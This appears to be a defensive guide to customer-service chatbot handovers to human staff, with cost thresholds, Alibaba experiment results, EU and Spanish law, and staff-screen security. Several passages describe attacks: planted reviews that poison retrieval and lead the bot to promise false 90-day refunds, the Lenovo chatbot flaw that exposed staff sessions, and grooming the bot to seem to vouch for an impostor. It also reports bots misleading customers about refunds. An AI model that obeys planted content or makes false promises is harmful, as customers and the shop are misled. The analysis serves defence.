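| Conflicting retrieval | Contradictions between the retrieved chunks | Different return periods for boots and gift cards | A conflict with a page that the search didn't return |
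| Low confidence | The model's probabilities, its rating of its own answer, or agreement between repeated answers | A correct answer with several possible wordings | A false answer that comes out the same every time |
| Repeated failure | The number of refusals or rephrased questions | A customer comparing five sizes | A customer who leaves after one bad answer |
| Frustration | A classifier for angry language | An excited message in capital letters | A polite customer who has given up |
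| Security flag | The result of an injection filter | "Ignore my last message, I meant size 8" | A false policy statement with no attack wording |

A customer's request for a person is the easiest trigger to get right, because with a button that is always visible, the bot doesn't have to guess what the customer wants. The bot should still recognise typed requests, since some customers won't notice the button.

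Handover by topic works best when the shop lists what the bot may handle and sends everything else to staff. A list of forbidden topics fails whenever a customer raises something nobody thought of. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in August 2024 in which Alibaba took the first, more cautious approach on its shopping site Taobao. Its AI system handled only chats about standardised problems, which made up less than 10% of the total, and workers handled the rest.

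Even those selected chats had a supervising worker. An algorithm passed a chat to the worker if the problem was beyond the system's abilities or the customer expressed frustration. The worker could also take over unprompted. The researchers point out that the frustration trigger often acts only after anger has built up. It is therefore a poor substitute for the other triggers, although it can catch some of what they miss.

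A minimum similarity score can detect questions the documents don't cover. If the shop sets the minimum at 0.70 and the best chunk for the question about gift boots scores 0.66, the bot hands the customer to staff. The expired winter promotion scores 0.85 for a question about sale boots, so the bot answers from it. The shop needs an expiry date on the promotion page to prevent that, because no minimum score would.

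A second model can check whether the retrieved chunks give contradictory answers to the question. This check would not have helped if Air Canada's bot had retrieved only the text with the 90-day rule. Before any customer asks, the shop can have software extract every returns period and refund amount from its 460 staff-written documents to look for conflicts. An employee can then decide which figure is right.

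Confidence measures give a number for every answer, but they don't check the answer against the facts. Some model providers report the probability of each token. The shop can also ask the model to rate its own answer, or run the question ten times and count how often the result is the same. If the only relevant document is out of date, the model may well give the same outdated answer all ten times.

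Sending every security flag to staff would be expensive. In the earlier example of a larger retailer, only 89 of 4,884 flagged sessions contained an attack. At €6 per handover, the retailer would pay about €29,300, or roughly €330 for each real attack. The retailer would do better to block any account change in a flagged session and keep the button for reaching a person.

### Declining to answer

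A bot abstains when it declines to answer because it lacks adequate grounds. Abstention differs from handover because a bot can decline without offering the customer any other help. When the returns bot declines, it should offer a person in the same message.

A model has to detect when its retrieved text doesn't contain the answer, which is hard when the text is on the right subject. Three chunks about boots, returns and gifts may look like enough to answer a question about returning gift boots.

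The shop can measure this by running the same questions twice. Suppose it chooses 200 questions that each depend on one chunk. With that chunk in the index, the bot answers 190 correctly and wrongly declines the other ten. The tester then removes the chunk, so the search returns only related text and the bot should decline. If it declines 120 questions and answers the other 80, it has declined in only 60% of the cases where its evidence was inadequate.

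A stricter system prompt might raise that figure to 85%, but it might also make the bot decline 30 of the 200 questions that it could have answered. The tester has to run both versions to find out.

gpt-5-mini refused often in Cui and Liu's tests, but those refusals involved planted text, so they don't show how often the model would detect a missing policy. Blocker documents can also exploit a model's caution.

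Declining more often reduces the number of wrong answers but leaves more questions for staff. Two figures describe the trade-off:

share answered = questions the bot answers / all questions

error rate = wrong answers / questions the bot answers

Suppose the shop collects 1,000 past questions, and staff check the bot's answer to each. The software gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1. The shop can then calculate what would happen if the bot declined every question whose answer scored below a certain level.

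| Lowest score at which the bot answers | Share answered | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 95 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 62 | 6.5% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 32 | 3.8% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 12 | 2.0% |

In this invented example, the bot avoids 33 wrong answers in the first step by declining 50 questions. Raising the limit from 0.7 to 0.9 avoids only 20 more wrong answers and sends another 250 questions to staff. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a wrong answer would be.

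### The cost rule

Let p be the chance that the bot's answer is wrong, C the cost of a wrong answer and H the cost of having a person deal with the question. If the bot answers, the expected cost is p × C, ignoring the small fee for running the model. If a person answers correctly, the cost is H. The bot should therefore hand over when:

p × C > H

Dividing both sides by C gives the threshold:

p > H / C

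Suppose handing a question to a person costs €6. If a wrong answer costs €60, the bot should hand over when the chance of a wrong answer is above 6/60, or 10%. If a wrong answer costs €600, the threshold falls to 1%. A question about a refund on an expensive order therefore needs a lower threshold than one about shoe sizes, even if the bot's confidence in both answers is the same.

For comparison, Air Canada had to pay $812.02. If handing the chat to a person had cost $6, the threshold would have been about 0.7%, and counting the time its staff spent on the emails and the tribunal would have lowered it further.

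The rule applies to each question, not to the average. In the example above, the 150 questions that score below 0.7 include 63 of the 95 errors, an error rate of 42%. A manager who looked only at the overall error rate of 9.5% might conclude that the bot should answer every question, because that rate is below the 10% threshold.

If each error costs €60 and the bot answers all 1,000 questions, its errors cost €5,700. With a limit of 0.7, staff answer 150 questions for €900 and the bot's 32 errors cost €1,920, for a total of €2,820. A limit of 0.9 costs slightly more, at €3,120, because staff answer many questions that the bot would have answered correctly.

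If each error costs €600, even a bot with a 2% error rate shouldn't answer any of these questions. The cheapest option is to send all 1,000 to staff for €6,000. With a limit of 0.9, the 12 remaining errors alone would cost €7,200.

The basic rule assumes that staff never make mistakes. If a person is wrong with probability q, the cost of handing over becomes H + q × C, and the threshold becomes:

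p > H / C + q

If staff are wrong 2% of the time, the threshold rises from 10% to 12% for the €60 error and from 1% to 3% for the €600 error. For the €600 error, staff mistakes add more to the threshold than wages do. The shop should also increase H to account for the customer's wait, especially at night.

C is easy to underestimate because the shop may never hear about refunds the bot wrongly refuses. The customer bears that loss, whereas the shop pays for wrongly promised refunds and notices them. A company that counts only its own losses will let the bot refuse too freely. Errors can also come in groups, as when the planted review produced 131 false promises.

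### Why the chance of error is hard to estimate

Answers to which the model gives a confidence score of 0.9 may be wrong 2% of the time on delivery questions and 15% of the time on warranty questions, so the score isn't the probability that an answer is right. The shop has to compare scores with checked answers separately for each subject, and repeat the comparison whenever it changes the model.

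Low thresholds require a lot of checked answers. By the 3/n rule from the launch tests, the shop needs about 30 answers without an error for a 10% threshold and about 300 for 1%. If it has 20 subjects, the 1% threshold requires about 6,000 answers. Even with 600 answers, 12 errors are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 3.5%.

Complaints are a poor substitute for this checking because many wrong answers never lead to one. New questions may also differ from past ones. In Cursor's case, a change to the product created a problem that no earlier test could have included.

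An attacker can make a bad answer look safe. A well-matched review that clearly states the false 90-day period may get a high similarity score and produce the same answer on every run. Such an attack raises the scores that the shop uses to estimate p, so the estimate is least reliable when the shop most needs it. An attacker might instead lower the scores so that the bot hands many customers over to staff.

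The shop can reduce this problem by relying more on C, which is harder for an attacker to change. The server has the price of the order and can check whether the request would change an account. It can send every refund question above €300 to a person, whatever the model's confidence score. This rule sends some easy questions to staff, but a planted review can't turn it off.

### How a containment target traps customers

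The containment rate is the share of conversations that end without a human agent joining. Managers like it because the software can measure it immediately and each contained conversation seems to save the cost of an agent. But the rate also includes conversations in which the customer gave up.

Suppose the returns bot has 1,000 conversations. It solves 600 problems and passes 300 customers to staff, and the other 100 customers give up. Staff solve 90% of the cases they receive. The containment rate is 70%, and 870 customers have their problems solved.

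The shop then moves the button for reaching staff behind three menus. The bot still solves 600 problems, but only 100 customers reach staff and 300 give up. The containment rate rises to 90% even though the bot's answers are no better, and the number of solved problems falls to 690.

The shop has saved €1,200 by avoiding 200 handovers, but it has also left 180 more customers with unsolved problems. If each of those customers costs the shop more than about €6.70 in lost orders, disputed payments or later phone calls, it loses more than it saved.

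In *People ‘Hate’ AI Customer Service Chatbots*, Small (2026) blames containment targets for trapping customers in loops. He cites a Qualtrics report in which nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, a failure rate four times that of AI use in general. The survey doesn't show that containment targets are the reason.

A better measure is whether the problem went away. In the Alibaba data, Wang and colleagues found that after 43% of chats, the customer contacted the platform again about the same issue within seven days. A company therefore can't treat the end of a chat as proof that the problem was solved. The figure doesn't measure how badly the AI did, because most of those chats had a human worker.

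Counting repeat contacts also misses some failures, because some customers give up for good and the customer with the false 90-day promise may not return for two months. Ratings don't make up for this, because customers rated only 17% of the Alibaba chats. The shop could read a random sample of contained conversations each week and ask some of those customers, a few weeks later, whether they got what they needed. That costs money, but a sample of 50 would probably reveal a problem as large as the hidden button.

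If managers still want to report containment, they should report it next to the share of problems solved. If containment rises but the share of problems solved does not, somebody has made it harder to reach a person.

### The law in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to make sure people know when they are communicating with an AI system, according to CADE's *EU AI Act transparency obligations take effect on 2 August*. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) adds that providers must design their systems to give users this information. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq (2026).

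The later date of 2 December 2026 applied only to the machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market, as Mondaq explains, so it never postponed the notice that a chatbot has to give. The guidelines the Commission published on 20 July aren't binding, but in its *EU AI Act Update*, Stephenson Harwood expects them to influence how national authorities enforce the rules.

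A support email from "Sam" with no sign that a bot wrote it would be hard to defend under Article 50 of the EU AI Act. But the article is about disclosure, so a company can comply with it and still offer no way to reach a person.

Spain's customer service law, Ley 10/2025 (BOE, 2025), goes further and forbids companies to use automatic systems as their only form of customer service. A chatbot must let customers ask for a person at any point in the conversation, and that person must answer in real time. Dissatisfied customers can ask for a supervisor.

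The law covers all companies that provide certain basic services, including energy, water, passenger transport and post. It also covers banks and telecoms companies, but the rules for their own sectors take priority. Other companies that sell mainly to consumers in Spain are covered if, in the previous financial year, they had at least 250 employees, more than €50 million in turnover or a balance sheet above €43 million. The invented shop is probably too small to be covered.

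Companies must also ensure that 95% of requests for a person receive an answer "on average" in under three minutes. This wording mixes a percentage with an average. Suppose 100 customers ask for a person, and 90 wait one minute, five wait 20 minutes and five never get an answer. The 95 who got an answer waited two minutes on average, which might seem to satisfy the rule, but only 90% of all customers got one within three minutes. A careful company would follow the stricter reading and aim to answer 95% of requests in under three minutes, especially as the law requires companies to prove that they comply.

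The law has been in force since 28 December 2025 but gives companies time to adapt. KPMG (2026) and Monlex (2026) both put this period at twelve months, which would make the deadline 28 December 2026. The law's preamble mentions six months, but Monlex bases its figure on the transitional provision, which sets the deadline.

In the United States, the rules depend partly on the state. California, for example, passed a law in 2018 against misleading people into thinking a bot is human in order to sell them something. The law doesn't create a right to reach a person.

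The EU may create such a right, but hasn't yet. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would give consumers the right to communicate with a human in customer service, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026). The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* describes a narrower option for existing customers who can't find a solution to their problem. Under the proposal, companies could still use chatbots.

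The European Parliament and the member states' governments can change or reject the proposal. As drafted, it would apply 12 months after it enters into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Even if both approved it immediately, companies wouldn't have to follow it before late 2027.

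## What people can repair after a handover

Reaching a person can solve the problem, though it doesn't always. Wang and colleagues, who analysed the Alibaba experiment, print a chat in which a customer had paid 653 and got only 598 back. The AI system replied that the refund had gone through and nothing was wrong. An employee then took over, asked for the order number, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest.

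The employee could repair this because the customer was still willing to talk and the employee had the authority to send more money. Many handovers lack at least one of these conditions.

### The Alibaba experiment

Alibaba randomly assigned 302 customer service workers to supervise its AI system from 15 to 31 August 2024, while 345 others handled every chat themselves. The researchers compared each group's results with its own from the previous two weeks, so that existing differences between the groups wouldn't count as effects of the AI. The data cover 680,676 chats over the whole month.

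In the chats that Alibaba picked as suitable for the AI system, the average rating fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale, relative to chats handled by workers without AI. These chats were also about 15% shorter.

Repeat contacts about the same issue rose by 2.3 percentage points in these chats, with a margin of error running from a slight fall to a rise of about five points. Wang and colleagues treat this as no significant change, but when they regrouped the data by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the AI system left more problems unsolved.

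In the chats that supervising workers handled without the AI, ratings rose slightly, by 0.091, and the workers switched to other customers less often. These chats made up 94% of the total, so the average rating across all chats hardly changed. A manager who looked only at that average would have missed the drop in the chats the AI handled.

### Four kinds of chat

Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 of the supervised chats by how they ended, and compared each one with a similar chat that a worker without AI had handled from the start. Staff took over from the AI in 65% of the supervised chats they sorted, although Alibaba had selected these chats as easy enough for the AI.

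| What happened | Share of chats | Length of chat | Repeat contacts within seven days | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm found a request beyond the AI's abilities | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| The algorithm detected frustration | 8.6% | 50% longer | Up 6.0 points | Down 0.928 |
| The worker took over unprompted | 12.3% | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.524 |
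| Nobody took over | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.858 |

The paper gives the changes in length as 19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and −64.6%, but these are coefficients for the logarithm of the length, not exact percentage changes. A coefficient of 0.191 means the length was multiplied by e^0.191, or about 1.21, so the table shows a 21% increase.

Technical handovers worked well. If a customer changed her request to something the AI couldn't do, a person could take over and leave her about as satisfied as if a person had helped her from the start, although it took longer.

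Frustration handovers had the worst results, but there were few of them. Weighting each group by its number of chats, these handovers account for less than a fifth of the total fall in ratings, while chats that nobody took over account for about two-thirds. Better handovers alone would therefore have left most of the loss in place. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked how the AI system wrote, because those customers came back with the same issue no more often than others.

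### Limits of the comparison

Alibaba assigned workers at random, but the researchers could not randomize which customers became frustrated. They instead matched chats by how they began, using the type of issue, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the records of the customer and worker.

Suppose two customers open with the same calm question about a late refund. One gets angry with the AI system, so her chat goes in the frustration group. The other, who is her match, talks to a person and stays calm. Human workers also make some customers angry, but the matching doesn't select those chats. Part of the 0.928 drop may therefore arise because chats that went badly are being compared to chats of every kind.

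The same problem makes the AI system look better in the chats that nobody took over, because that group leaves out most chats in which something visibly went wrong. Ratings in that group were still 0.858 lower, so the AI's real effect on ratings may well have been worse.

Wang and colleagues conclude that early takeovers by staff limited the damage. The evidence is good for repeat contacts, where early takeovers did about nine points better than handovers triggered by frustration. The gap in ratings, about 0.4, could be chance, because few customers left a rating. Staff also chose which chats to take over and may have picked the ones they thought they could save.

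The system also dates from 2024, so the shares in the table may be out of date. A current model might frustrate fewer customers or detect sooner that it can't help.

### Did staff give up on angry customers?

After a frustration handover, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with about ten after other handovers. They asked fewer useful questions, offered weaker solutions, and took the initiative less often (in 44% of chats, compared with about 57%), but they showed just as much empathy. A language model judged the content of the chats, and trained people who checked samples agreed with it more than 90% of the time.

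Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to learned helplessness, the passivity people show when they believe their actions won't matter. By the time the algorithm reacts, the customer is already angry, and the worker sees little point in trying. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, gives this as the reason workers put in less effort in the Tuck School of Business's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*.

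This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't measure what the workers believed. The workers may have written less because the AI had already asked the obvious questions, or because the customer had stopped answering. One fewer message is also a small difference compared with a rating drop of almost a full point.

The paper also reports that workers contributed 43% of the exchanges in these chats, compared with 60% to 65% in the others. This is weak evidence of low effort, because frustration handovers came late. The AI system had already handled more of the conversation by then, so the workers' share would have been smaller however hard they tried.

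Pay may also have mattered. Alibaba paid workers by the chat and apparently excluded chats suited to AI from its quality bonus, which gave workers a reason to finish a hopeless chat quickly. This was true of all four groups, so pay alone can't explain the differences between them.

A shop can act on the results without knowing which explanation is right. It can hand customers over before they are angry, and it can stop paying staff by the number of chats they close.

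### Replying after a bot has failed

Customers may judge from the first few messages after a handover whether they have reached a person. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 customer service workers and over 250,000 conversations. A subscription company gave its staff a tool that suggested replies, and the workers who had it answered 22% faster. Customers' messages also became more positive.

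But customers who had just come from a bot that failed them suspected they were still talking to a bot if the worker answered very quickly. Slower replies improved their mood.

Deliberate delays seem a poor remedy, since they also slow service for customers who never doubted they had reached a person. The employee could instead give her name and mention a detail from the earlier chat, such as the boots and the date they arrived, though the study didn't test this. The *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* suggest a similar remedy, a message explaining that AI only offers suggestions to the employee and doesn't replace her.

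Staff also used the suggested replies slightly less often after the bot had misunderstood a customer. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because staff trusted the tool less or because they wanted to avoid sounding like a machine to someone already annoyed.

Repeat complaints hardly improved. With the tool, staff gave these customers more information but no more solutions. One customer kept receiving the wrong deliveries, and the tool traced the problem to a new warehouse. The employee offered credit, but the customer said this was "not a solution" and asked how the company planned to fix the cause. Nobody in the chat could fix the problem at the warehouse. To do more than apologize for a recurring fault, support staff need a named person they can send it to.

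The data cover December 2020 to November 2021, before today's language models. Customers now know that a bot can write fluently, so they may be quicker to suspect that they are talking to one.

More recent evidence comes from an earlier Taobao system that also wrote for staff. It gave the worker a short summary of the customer's problem and a draft solution, according to Tuck School of Business. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI in Action* that chats became faster and earned higher ratings, with no significant change in repeat contacts. Ratings fell in the other Taobao experiment, where AI wrote to customers itself. The two experiments involved different systems and chats, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is a reason for a shop to try AI suggestions for staff before it lets a bot handle more on its own.

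### What the employee should receive

None of these experiments compared different handover notes, so this list is based on what an employee has to decide. The employee needs to know who the customer is, what the customer wants, what the bot has already said or done, and why the handover happened.

Suppose the customer who wore her boots once has received the false 90-day answer and now asks for a person. The employee's screen could show this:

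| Item | What the employee sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "I've worn these boots once. Can I still return them?" | The customer's own words |
| Identity | Logged in as customer 1182, no further check | Server |
| Order | Boots, €140, delivered 29 September | Order database |
| Sources used | Returns policy (written by staff), review 207 (written by a customer), boot warranty (written by staff) | Search record |
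| Promises | 90 days to return the boots, even if worn | The bot's exact reply |
| Actions taken | None | Server log |
| Reason for handover | The customer asked for a person | Button press |
| Summary | "Customer is entitled to a refund." | Written by the bot, unchecked |

The summary is wrong, and a busy employee would read that line first. If the model filled in the whole table, one planted review could put the same false claim in every row. Ordinary software should therefore copy the facts from the server and the logs, and the screen should label the summary as written by the bot.

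"Identity verified" would be too vague for the second row. A login shows that somebody has the password, which may be enough to discuss a pair of boots but not to change the email address on the account. Without the row for actions, an employee might not see that the bot has already requested a refund and could issue a second one.

With this record, the employee can see that the policy excludes worn boots and that the 90-day figure came from a review. The customer had worn the boots before she asked, so the false answer probably hasn't harmed her yet, and an apology and correction may be enough. A customer who wore her boots because the bot said she could still return them has a much better claim. The employee also needs the full conversation, because she can't tell these cases apart without seeing the order of events.

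A handover is only useful if the support agent can act on what she learns. A shop might let her refund up to €150 without asking anyone, so that she can honour a false promise the chatbot made. Air Canada's staff admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot's answer was misleading, but the airline did not pay until the tribunal ordered it to.

### How many people a handover takes

Suppose the larger retailer, with 3,000 sessions a day, discovers poisoned documents and restricts its bot for a day. As a result, 1,500 more customers than usual go to staff. The average chat in the Alibaba data lasted 462 seconds, so the extra chats add up to:

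1,500 × 462 / 3,600 ≈ 193 hours of chat

Workers at Alibaba handled an average of 3.14 chats at once, which reduces the staff time to:

193 / 3.14 ≈ 61 worker-hours

Eight people working eight-hour shifts could cover that, if they took no breaks and customers arrived at an even pace.

This estimate seems too optimistic. In the same data, workers actively used each chat's window for an average of 248 seconds. If an employee can attend to only one window at a time, 1,500 chats need about 103 hours of attention, or 13 people. The two estimates probably differ because the researchers counted simultaneous chats at the moment a new one began, when a worker is busier than usual. The retailer should plan for 13 people.

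Customers also don't arrive at an even pace. If 500 arrive within two hours, they need about 34 hours of attention in that time, which would take more than 17 people. Five people would need almost 21 hours of uninterrupted work to handle all 1,500 chats.

It is unclear whether a chat handed over by a bot takes more or less staff time than an average one, because the longer chats in the Alibaba table include the time the AI system spent before the handover. A retailer can measure the staff time in its own handovers and use that figure instead of the 248 seconds.

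The company must also decide who takes these chats. Specialists who only supervise the bot and take over when it fails might notice trouble earlier. But they would deal with annoyed customers all day, and Wang and colleagues warn that they could lose touch with ordinary support work. Lu recommends extra training, incentives and recognition for people in such jobs. Staff who also handle ordinary chats keep their skills, as in the Alibaba experiment, but they may step in too late.

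A company that cuts its support team too far may not have enough people for either arrangement. According to Tuck School of Business, the payments company Klarna replaced most of its customer service staff with AI in 2024 and later brought people back. Hiring and training people takes far longer than the one bad day in this example.

### When nobody is available

The small shop has no staff at 3 a.m., and the retailer's queue may be hours long. Either way, the bot should immediately tell the customer this and say honestly when to expect a reply. It should save the request with a reference number and let her choose between an email and a call.

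The shop should also make sure that the customer isn't worse off for waiting. If she asks about a return on day 13 and an employee answers on day 15, the server should count the return as requested on day 13.

A customer's report that someone has taken over her account can't wait until morning, so the server can block refunds and address changes until an employee has reviewed the report. A stranger might request the block out of malice, but a false report does far less harm than leaving a real thief free to act. The bot doesn't have to decide who is telling the truth, because the block moves no money and an employee can lift it.

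A long queue also makes it tempting to let the bot answer more questions. Under the cost rule, if a long wait raises the cost of a handover from €6 to €20, the threshold for handing over a question where a mistake costs €60 rises from a 10% chance of error to 33%. That may be sensible for questions about shoe sizes. But an attacker who can fill the queue with fake requests could then make the bot answer questions it would normally pass to staff. Refunds and account changes should therefore follow the same rules however long the queue is.

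When staff return, they should handle the saved requests in order of urgency. For example, they should help a customer whose parcel is on its way to a thief's address before they answer questions about sizes.

### Why a handover is not a security boundary

A handover sends the customer's messages, the bot's replies and perhaps passages from the knowledge base to an employee's screen, so it does not block content as a security boundary would. That employee can usually do more than the bot, such as issue refunds, open other accounts and override the usual rules.

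In August 2025, researchers at Cybernews reported that they could get Lenovo's support bot, Lena, to produce output that a web browser treated as code, which could expose session cookies. When the chat moved to a support employee, the employee's browser opened the same conversation and exposed the employee's session too, according to BetaNews' *Lenovo's Lena AI chatbot had weakness that let attackers hijack sessions*. An attacker might then have entered the support system without a password and read other customers' chats.

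Fisher (2025), in *Lenovo’s Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information*, writes that Lenovo confirmed the flaw and quickly moved to secure its systems, and that nothing suggests criminals exploited the flaw. But the AI-generated OECD entry treats the harm as having happened. Fisher's account is better supported, because the researchers demonstrated the flaw themselves and nobody has identified a victim.

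According to mldangelo, Eurostar's similar flaw would have become serious in this situation. A company that adds a live handover to an existing bot should therefore recheck its old display flaws, because a harmless one may have become dangerous.

An attacker can also try to deceive the employee. He might spend ten messages getting the bot to treat him as the account holder, then ask for a person. The employee then reads a calm conversation in which the company's software seems to have confirmed the attacker's identity. This attack needs no code and can succeed even when the chat window works perfectly.

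### Safeguards for staff

Like the log viewer, the staff screen should show customers' messages, retrieved passages and the bot's replies as plain text, so that the employee's browser never runs code in them. Links should stay inactive unless they lead to a site the shop has approved, and the screen shouldn't load images from outside addresses. Before launch, a tester can send harmless formatting through the bot, such as a word marked as bold, and hand the chat over. If the word appears in bold on the staff screen, the screen is rendering formatting codes instead of showing them as plain text.

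The shop should assume that this will fail one day and, as Fisher recommends, restrict session privileges to limit what a stolen session can do. For example, the employee's session could open only the chats assigned to her, expire at the end of her shift, and require a new login for any change to an account. A standard setting can also make her browser block code on the page from reading session cookies, which prevents the simplest thefts.

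Employees should verify a customer's identity in a way that doesn't depend on the conversation. For a question about delivery times, the existing login may be enough. Before changing an email address or sending a refund to a new card, the employee should have the server send a code to the contact details already on file. She should do this even if the bot reports that it has already checked or the customer says that another employee did. At Meta, the server lacked the necessary check, and staff who relied on the same server would have made the same mistake.

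The screen should show who wrote each passage, as in the sample table. A label such as "company knowledge base" isn't enough, since it could also cover the forum comments that Ayoub and De Ceukelaire warned about. If the employee sees that the 90-day figure came from review 207, she can reject it within seconds and report the review. Any AI assistant she uses should get the same labels.

Finally, the employee who takes over the chat needs the authority to refuse. An attacker will often claim to be in a hurry, quote the bot's promise and threaten a bad rating. If the shop judges staff by ratings and chat length, it is easiest for the employee to agree. The shop can tell staff in writing that they may pause any request while they check the customer's identity, and it can leave those chats out of their ratings and speed figures. It can also require a second employee to approve refunds above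 a set amount. The second employee should look at the order and the server log before reading the conversation.

The recovery procedure for customers who have lost access to their old email address should include a stated waiting time and a notice to that address, so the real owner can object before anything changes.
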